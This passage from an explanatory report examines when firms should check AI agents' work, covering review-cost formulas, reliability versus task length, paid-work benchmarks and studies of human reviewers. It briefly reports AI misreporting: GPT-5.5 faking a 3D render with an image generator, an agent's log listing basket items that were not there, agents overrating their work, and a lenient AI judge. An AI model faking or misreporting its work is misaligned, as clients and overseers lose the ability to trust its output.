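*Cost = (M + R)[1 − (1 − w)<sup>n</sup>] / w + (1 − w)<sup>n</sup>H*

With no limit on the number of attempts, this approaches (*M* + *R*)/*w*. The table shows how many times cheaper each method was than an unaided expert, so a figure below 1 means the method cost more.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 12.5% | 39.0% |
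| Model's running cost alone | 5,172× | 474× |
| Try once, then fix it | 0.90× | 1.18× |
| Keep trying | 0.53× | 1.63× |

GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert before counting the cost of having someone read its output, which reduced that advantage. Its speed advantage was smaller still, at 1.12 times for one attempt and 1.39 times for repeated attempts.

Retrying helped GPT-5 and hurt GPT-4o because each attempt cost about $86 to review and saved an average of $141 with GPT-5 but $45 with GPT-4o. These savings are the chance that an attempt succeeded, 39% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o, multiplied by the $361 of work that a success avoided. The break-even win rate under either method is (*M* + *R*)/*H*, or about 24%.

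Patwardhan and colleagues note that they probably penalise the models too much, because experts would get faster at reviewing and would correct their instructions after a failed attempt. They also left out the cost of reviewing the human's work, though many firms would review it anyway.

The formula also leaves out catastrophic mistakes. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is nearly 2% of all tasks. If a reviewer missed a tenth of these and each missed one cost $20,000, the loss would average about $37 per task, compared with the $54 that a single attempt with GPT-5 saved.

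We can also use these costs to calculate the earlier threshold for dropping review. If an uncaught failure costs five times as much as the expert's work, and reviewers catch 90% of failures, the firm should keep reviewing until the agent is about 93% reliable. GPT-5's win rate was far lower, though beating an expert is harder than producing acceptable work.

### Why long tasks are harder to leave unchecked

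A longer job gives an agent more chances to fail. If a job has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and any mistake ruins the job, then the agent's reliability on the whole job is *r*<sup>n</sup>. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step job only 61% of the time. To complete 95.8% of such jobs, it has to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

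Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of this that doesn't require anyone to count steps. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the work as a skilled human would do it. Its reliability on a task of length *t* is then:

*p = 2<sup>−t/T</sup>*

*T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. It acts as a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

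An agent is therefore highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. In this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of *T*, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. The agent reaches 95.8% reliability only on tasks about 6% as long as *T*.

The cost thresholds depend only on the ratios between costs, so they stay the same if every cost grows in proportion to the length of the task. Suppose costs do grow this way, with the ratios from the $2,000 example, and the agent's 50% horizon is ten hours. Then the firm's cheapest option is to leave the agent unchecked on tasks of up to about 37 minutes, check its work on longer tasks of up to almost 13 hours, and give anything longer to a person.

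The agent's 50% horizon would have to double four times for the unsupervised limit to reach ten hours. That would take 28 months at the seven-month doubling time Ord used, or 16 months if the horizon doubled every four months.

### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Ord based his model on data from METR, an organisation that measures AI agents' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. The paper also cautions that its data set is too small to measure 95% horizons with confidence, although high reliabilities matter most for unsupervised work.

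In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

*p = 2<sup>−(t/T)<sup>k</sup></sup>*

If *k* is 1, this is the constant-rate model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, so agents fail more often on short tasks than the constant-rate model predicts and less often on long ones.

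METR fits a third curve, the log-logistic, to the same data. The three curves agree at 50% by construction but diverge at 95.8%:

| Curve | Longest task at 95.8% reliability, with a ten-hour 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 37 minutes |
| Log-logistic, with an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon | 16 minutes |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 6 minutes |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the log-logistic curve's. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". The choice of curve matters much less for supervised work, which is worthwhile down to a reliability of 41%. With *k* at 0.6, the longest task worth giving to a supervised agent rises from about 13 hours to 15.

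A curve with *k* below 1 also doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent fails on 25.5% of tasks in the first hour. Those left are mostly easy, so the agent fails on 17.4% of the remaining tasks in the second hour, even though the hourly chance of failure on each task hasn't changed.

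Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't distinguish these explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. If each task has its own constant failure rate, succeeding at it twice is as hard as succeeding once at a similar task twice as long. The horizon for two successes should then be half the horizon for one. It should be less than half if the failure rate falls during a task, and more than half if it rises.

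Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. The results suggested a rising rate for the five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases. That finding depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and it disappears in the newer release when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing. A rising rate could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs to do it.

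Zhao cites a finding that METR's repeated runs of one agent on one task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. If GDPval tasks behave similarly, a model's second attempt at a task it has just failed will succeed less often than its average win rate suggests. "Keep trying" would then save less than the table suggests, unless the expert improves the instructions between attempts.

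Because of the same pattern, a firm that can recognise the hard jobs can save money by reviewing only those. Suppose an agent is 99.5% reliable on half of a firm's jobs and 92% on the other half. With the costs in the $2,000 example, reviewing every job or none costs an average of about $94 per job. Reviewing only the harder half lowers the average to about $67.

### Checking only some steps

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose a rule for deciding which steps of a job need a person. A step goes to a person if any of these is true:

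- The firm's records contain too few examples of the same situation.
- People have responded to the situation in too many different ways.
- Too much money is at stake.

They measure the variety of past responses by entropy. The entropy is 2 bits if people have chosen equally often among four next steps, and zero if people have always chosen the same one.

The expected cost of a job is then:

*Cost = c<sub>A</sub> × steps + (c<sub>H</sub> − c<sub>A</sub>) × steps sent to a person + λ × errors in the other steps*

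Here *c*<sub>A</sub> is the cost of a step the agent takes alone, *c*<sub>H</sub> the cost of a step that goes to a person, and λ the cost of an error.

Pal and Bhattacharya applied the rule to 251,734 purchases at a multinational company, following each from order to payment. With the entropy limit at 2 bits, the agent could take 72.2% of steps alone, but only 49.6% of purchases needed no person. With the limit at 1.5 bits, the figures fell to 53.3% and 7.1%. A firm may therefore still need a person for most jobs even when an agent can take most of the steps alone.

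At the 2-bit limit, 72.2% of steps needed no person. If steps needed a person independently of one another, only about 20% of purchases with five decisions would finish without one. The actual share was much higher because the difficult steps tended to occur in the same purchases.

The researchers then simulated an agent that learned from the earlier 80% of purchases and always took the most common next step. They tested it on the remaining purchases:

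| Entropy limit | Steps sent to a person, per purchase | Accuracy of the agent's own steps | Purchases finished with no person and no mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 68.4% | 3.3% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 63.7% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 61.5% | 23.1% |

These results are weak evidence of how well a language model would do. The simulated agent was very simple, and the test counted any step that differed from what the company's staff had done as a mismatch, even if it would have worked.

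The test results show how to choose the limit. Purchases in the test took about 5.5 decisions each, so raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 bits removes 0.76 human steps per purchase and adds about 0.39 errors. If a human step costs $5 more than an automatic one, the higher limit saves $3.80 per purchase, which is worthwhile only if an error costs less than about $10.

### When the person checking bears only part of the loss

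In practice, an employee often decides whether to check the agent's work, whereas the analysis so far has assumed that the firm makes every decision. Suppose the employee does all the work of reviewing and redoing a job, but bears only $500 of the $2,000 loss from an uncaught failure. Checking then stops being worthwhile for the employee once the agent's reliability reaches 33%, although the firm wants it to continue until reliability reaches 95.8%.

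Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker chooses what share of tasks to delegate to an AI and how much effort to spend verifying its output. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort, while the institution usually has more to lose from failure and less reason to care about the worker's effort.

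In the basic model, for a given level of verification, each extra task the worker delegates brings the same gain or loss, so a worker who gains from delegating one task gains from delegating them all. The best choice is always to do everything by hand, delegate everything and verify it, or delegate everything without checking. Near the boundaries between these options, a tiny change in the worker's skill or the AI's can make the worker switch.

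The paper's illustrative numbers show how abrupt the switch to delegation can be. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also bears 30% of the worker's effort. A worker who can't spot the AI's errors therefore loses 10% of 14 points, or 1.4, by delegating. That worker does every task by hand if it takes slightly less than 1.4 points of effort, and delegates every task if it takes slightly more. The worker is almost indifferent at that threshold, but the institution loses about 2.2 points per task when the worker switches to delegating.

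A more reliable AI can lower some workers' success rates by leading them to delegate. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, this worker loses only 0.7 points of success by delegating. Workers who value the saved effort at between 0.7 and 1.4 points now delegate the work instead of doing it themselves, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Workers who are good at finding the AI's errors can do better with it than alone.

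Huang and colleagues also show how the model could use real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 cases fully right alone and 15 with the AI's help, but spent about a third less time on each case with help. The AI alone got 14 right. The two-case difference between the clinician's results could easily be chance, and the researchers present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not a test of the theory.

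The sharp switches depend partly on the assumption that delegating the hundredth task is as easy as delegating the first. If each additional task is harder to delegate, some workers in the model delegate only part of their work, and the change is more gradual. Rewarding visible verification makes more workers in the model check what they delegate, although the size of the effect depends on their skill.

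### When the firm bears only part of the loss

A firm can have the same bad incentive as its employees. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying it can't fall nearly as fast because verification takes human time and experience. They divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
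|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They expect the runaway risk zone to grow as agents take on longer tasks. In this zone, by their account, firms find it profitable to deploy agents without verifying what the agents do. They point out that the first popular uses of generative AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced results a person could judge in seconds.

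The threshold formula supports only part of this argument. Falling running costs make agents cheaper than people, but they don't make unsupervised agents cheaper than supervised ones. Firms drop review when agents become more reliable, when review costs more or catches less, or when someone else pays for the failures. Longer tasks may well raise the cost of review, but they also tend to lower reliability, which makes review more valuable.

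Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to verify AI, because two systems may share blind spots. In the $2,000 example, an AI reviewer that costs $2 and catches half of all failures would be worth keeping until the agent's reliability reached 99.75%. But if the reviewer misses the same expensive failures as the agent, it saves less money than its detection rate suggests.

Their argument is strongest where outsiders bear the loss. Suppose an agent is 97% reliable and each uncaught failure costs $20,000, of which the firm pays $2,000 and its customers pay the rest. Dropping review cuts the firm's own average cost per job from about $87 to $70, but raises the total cost, including customers' losses, from $141 to $610. If the firm had to pay the full $20,000, it would keep the reviewer until the agent's reliability reached 99.7%.

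## How often agents finish paid work to an acceptable standard

In the earlier $2,000 example, an agent becomes worth using under supervision once it succeeds on about 41% of jobs, and worth using unchecked at almost 96%. Researchers have tested agents on work that people do for money, and the results depend heavily on the test. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 did at least as well as a professional on 71% of the tasks in one test and on 2.5% of the projects in another.

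### Three tests of paid work

The 71% comes from OpenAI's GDPval, also the source of the costs in the earlier comparison of experts and models. Its tasks include pricing an order for a medical-equipment customer and compiling a report on an insurance claim. Graders compare the model's work with a professional's and either pick the better one or call it a tie. When OpenAI published the test in 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of three such tests for the research organisation Epoch AI.

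If a model and a professional were equally good and 14% of comparisons ended in ties, the model would win or tie 57% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of the time, so it did better than the professionals by this measure. The share of its work that a client would accept could be higher or lower than 74%, because a report that loses to an excellent one may still be good enough to use, and a report that wins may contain a mistake that makes it useless.

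OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, which has longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra. Without the scores, that gain doesn't show how often the work is good enough. OpenAI also gave no score on the original GDPval when it announced GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

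APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, also includes irrelevant files like those on an office computer. In one task, the agent has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also holds files about another client and about privacy laws elsewhere. An AI model then checks the answer against a list of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%.

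The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the website Upwork. Human reviewers compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and 46 co-authors reported that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

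By July 2026, the best AI agent tested had finished 15.8% of projects to an acceptable standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that rate for Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page shows the same rate, about 38 of 240 projects, but has no score for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1%, but for only 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

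| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Files supplied | Only those needed | Many irrelevant ones | Only those needed |
| Grader | Human experts | AI with a list of facts | Human experts |
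| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

### How much of the rise came from better models

The agents of July 2026 worked under much better conditions than those of the first round, in October 2025. According to Brand and Burnham, the earlier agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics chip for projects that required one.

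Better conditions probably don't explain most of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents, but it completed only 3.75% of projects. Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. But Fable 5 costs more to run, and the testers set both budgets high enough for most projects to finish.

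The testers also added a second agent that inspects the first one's files as a demanding client would and sends them back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own work, but it gives no figure for the improvement. The designers required an inspection after each draft, so some of the gain comes from a fixed workflow rather than the agents' own planning.

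Even at a 15.8% success rate, an agent would probably not save enough to cover its costs on an average project. The freelancers' projects cost $633 on average, so replacing the freelancer 15.8% of the time would save about $100 per project. That has to cover both the review and the agent's running cost, which could reach $150 for Fable 5. This estimate assumes that the agent succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects and that its failures are worthless, although a rough 3D model might save a designer some time.

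A firm could do better by giving agents only the kinds of project they are good at. At launch, agents succeeded mostly at audio editing, logos and adverts, report writing and data retrieval. If an agent completed 60% of a firm's $200 logo projects, each attempt would save $120 on average, before the costs of running the agent and reviewing its work.

### Why the scores differ so much

Task length alone doesn't seem to explain the differences in scores between benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index has the longest tasks and the lowest scores, but APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, and models do worse on it than on GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, agents succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. The Center for AI Safety says agents still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but can finish some coding and digital art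 in minutes that would take a person hours.

The type of output matters more. GDPval tasks mostly require text and office files, while freelancers on the Remote Labor Index made animations and architectural drawings. Brand and Burnham note that AI models are generally weaker at such work than at text. The test computers also ran Linux, so agents couldn't use Photoshop or Fusion 360 and had to use less capable free programs. One early setup gave agents a separate video model that often drew text wrongly. A firm with better software might therefore get better results from the same agent.

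Reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of the projects that the first agents failed, and missing or unfinished work in 35.7%. Newer agents' work looks better but is still not professional. For example, Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but up close, the prongs that hold the stone showed low-effort modelling.

Clutter also lowers scores, though its effect can't be isolated in APEX-Agents because the designers also used language models to make the tasks harder. A newer test, AA-Briefcase, contains projects that would take people several weeks, with information scattered across thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5, the best model, met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

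That 3% is low partly because one missed requirement counts as failure. If an agent's mistakes were independent and it met each of 20 requirements 85% of the time, it would meet all 20 on only 4% of tasks. The stricter count suits some kinds of work better than others. A client can easily add a missing chart to a slide deck, but a wrong figure in a company valuation may make the rest of it worthless.

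Some tests are difficult by design. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx from tasks in 11 fields where it expects AI to earn the most, including chip design, finance and biology. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported a best score of 12%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra took first place later in November. They argue that a test should cover the fields where AI will have the most impact, instead of sampling the whole economy. That is reasonable for tracking the best models, but the 12% score doesn't measure the share of ordinary work that agents can do.

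The choice of grader can change the result as well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models, of whose projects human reviewers had accepted 3.3%. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by human reviewers | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a picture of a bathroom from its 3D model, but it faked the picture with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the fake, and current AI is bad at operating 3D software. The AI judge in APEX-Agents has an easier task because it mostly compares written answers with known facts.

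Human review is also an imperfect standard. Scale Labs reports that its reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

### Finished tasks and finished jobs

Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores higher on these tests to be more useful, but they don't think even very high scores would mean AI could replace whole professions. People would delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do.

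Their main reason is that the tasks are unusually self-contained. The agent receives complete instructions, works alone and hands in one set of files. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, ask questions halfway through and take account of the company's other plans. By Amdahl's law, if this work takes half of a consultant's week, an agent that did the other half perfectly and instantly could at most double the consultant's output.

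The tests also leave out much of the work for which planning should matter most. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing directly with the client, such as tutoring, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent could run a business, where client contact and slow results are common.

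The tests also don't compare agents with other ways of using AI. One GDPval task is to answer a customer's question, but a person could get a draft from a chat assistant and send it themselves. GDPval's 74% therefore partly measures how good AI has become as a tool. Scores are much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which depends more on acting because the agent has to operate design software, look at the result and correct it.

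Epoch gives AI models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use the staff's tools, and Epoch holds their work to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covered six models, including the successors of those two, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small research organisation grading its own kind of work, so other employers might get different results. But these models are among the newest available, and their work still needs a good deal of correction by a person.

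### How quickly success falls with longer tasks

METR's time horizons also indicate how reliable agents are, because METR reports them at success rates of both 50% and 80%. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about 9% as long. If its failure rate had been constant throughout each task, as Ord first proposed, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, or 32% as long as the 50% horizon.

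METR doesn't report 95% or 99% horizons, but the curves from the previous section can be extended to them. The constant-rate curve below uses only the 50% horizon, while the other two also pass through the 80% horizon:

| Curve | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 21 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 27 minutes | 2 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull | 27 minutes | 1 minute | 2 seconds |

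Nobody knows the true 99% horizon, and a few flawed tasks are enough to distort the estimates in the 99% column. If a mistake in the test makes 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent can reach 99% at any task length. The 95% column is also an extrapolation, but all three curves put that horizon below half an hour for a model that could complete tasks of almost five hours half the time.

Most of METR's tasks also involve software, and a program can usually score the results, which it can't do for most office work. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it can no longer measure the strongest agents precisely. A time horizon also only makes sense if longer tasks are harder, and the Remote Labor Index suggests this is not true of remote work in general. A firm that wants to know how often an agent will succeed at animations that take a person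 20 hours to make would learn little from the agent's time horizon on software.

### Whether an agent succeeds every time

An agent with 80% reliability might always succeed at 80% of a firm's jobs and always fail at the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of succeeding at each job. The first kind is easier to use because the firm can learn which jobs it fails at and give them to people. The second kind might fail at any job, although a second attempt will often succeed.

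To tell these agents apart, researchers have to run the same task several times, and most published scores don't include those results. One exception is AA-AnalystAgent, in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

A model that answers 62.5% of questions correctly in all five attempts could have a much higher average accuracy on a single attempt. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, its average would be 91%. If it always failed the other questions, its average would be 62.5%. A buyer who sees only an average can't tell how much of the work the model will get right every time.

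It is also unclear whether reliability is rising as fast as capability. Kapoor, Narayanan and Rabanser found that reliability lagged well behind accuracy. METR's figures suggest the same. The 80% horizons in its 2025 paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, and Opus 4.5's was about eleven times shorter. But Opus 4.5 is only one model, and METR had few long tasks to measure it with. Even if both horizons doubled every four months, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would need about 14 months to reach the current length of its 50% horizon.

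Agents' remaining mistakes may also be getting harder to find. The Decoder reports that on AA-Briefcase, weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that appear only when someone combines several sources. If an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 95% but reviewers caught only 60% of its failures instead of 90%, 2% of jobs would still have an uncaught failure.

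## What human review costs and how many errors it catches

In the earlier $2,000 example, a firm whose agent is 95% reliable should pay $60 to review each job only if reviewers catch at least 75% of the agent's failures. If they catch 60%, a $60 review prevents $48 of losses on average, so the firm would do better without it. Most of the recent evidence on what review costs and catches comes from software, where companies keep a record of every change and who approved it.

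### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

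By the end, each active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI probably caused only part of this increase. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, adjusted for company-wide changes, and reached a main estimate of a 1.46-fold rise. That estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI.

The company's total number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The table applies the reported shares to every 100 changes the company used to make:

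| | Before (100 changes) | April 2026 (310 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. AI reviewers took over much of the work, going from covering about 19% of changes to 84%. Some changes approved without comment may have been read carefully, so these approvals don't prove that reviewers had stopped paying attention.

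The company saw no sudden fall in quality. It merged 85% of proposed changes, compared with 91% before, and the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, since developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. Still, the result suggests that the company lost little in the short run by reviewing less.

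Other companies may have done worse than the one He and colleagues studied, which had unusually good conditions, including many new code repositories and no spending limits on AI tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking engineering work. In that data, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than output.

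Human review is also uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat its code. Among the heaviest automators, the rate fell below 30%, though it had been only about 50% before agentic tools arrived.

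### Whether supervised work saves time

A developer who supervises an AI also has to write instructions, wait for results and correct mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured how AI affected the total time tasks took. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. People who supervise AI may therefore be unable to tell whether it is saving them time.

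Those tools are now old, and in February 2026 METR (2026) reported a second trial with newer ones. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

The second trial probably understates the saving. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to record how long each task took, since they worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

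In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, gave the lowest estimates of added value.

### Why some work is cheap to check

An agent under supervision is most useful when its work is much easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes seconds. A computer can run thousands of tests on a piece of code while the programmer does something else. A formal proof is even easier to check, because a small program can verify every step, although a person still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted.

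Checking takes much more effort when the reviewer has to repeat the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of people supervising a web-browsing agent, included the task of listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe website. A reviewer can easily confirm that a listed recipe contains tuna, but has to search the website again to find out whether the agent missed one. Many business questions are similar, such as whether a contract omits a necessary clause or whether a cheaper supplier exists.

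Most office work probably falls between these extremes. On GDPval, for example, a review cost almost a quarter as much as the work itself.

Reviewers who see only the finished work may also miss what an agent did along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents work, because reviewing output doesn't reliably catch errors and most firms can't afford to test multi-step behaviour thoroughly. But participants in the web-browsing study wanted to do other things while the agent ran, and found its long record of steps tedious to read when they came back.

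### How many errors people catch

In the first part of that study, twelve employees of a large technology company each gave the agent three everyday tasks at once. They could edit its plan, watch it work and take over the browser. Even so, 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to completion produced a wrong result:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online order | 1 of 9 |
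| List every tuna appetiser on a website | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. These figures leave out the errors that people noticed and fixed, so they are not detection rates. They do show that the work can still be wrong when people have the means to correct an agent.

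Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. With only twelve people, the test could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

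People are much better at noticing errors when a check visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that returned correct code, code that visibly failed a check, or code with a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the defects that the checks didn't catch, while feeling confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

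This limits what a reviewer adds, since software can automatically send visibly failing code back to the agent. Human reviewers are most needed for defects that cause no visible failure, which people are bad at finding.

Reviewers also tend to become less attentive as errors become rarer. One of twelve regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Being less attentive can be a sensible response to a more reliable agent, but rare errors also make careless review hard to notice. If an agent gets 0.1% of its changes wrong and a reviewer reads 20 each working day, the reviewer will meet one error every ten weeks on average. Until an error appears, a careless reviewer has missed nothing and so has the same record as a careful one.

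A firm can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. If a reviewer catches 48 of 60 planted errors, the detection rate is about 80%, give or take ten percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, or the estimate will be too high.

Reviewers may also get worse if they stop doing the work themselves. Another interviewed user said their programming skills were getting rusty because they generated all their code with AI. In the earlier colonoscopy study, doctors found fewer growths without AI after they had begun using it routinely, which suggests that the same may happen in medicine. If a firm keeps only reviewers, a detection rate that starts at 90% could therefore fall.

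### When a person makes the result worse

Reviewers can also reject or spoil good work. To find out whether people improve on AI overall, researchers compare a person working with AI against the person alone and the AI alone. They often report the result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means the average score in one group is better than about 69% of scores in the other.

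Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 420 papers that were almost all new:

| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
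| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helps people, but a person and an AI together do worse than the better of them would alone. The second comparison is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis come with a score for the AI alone. The experiments also varied greatly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that in the 2024 analysis, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain.

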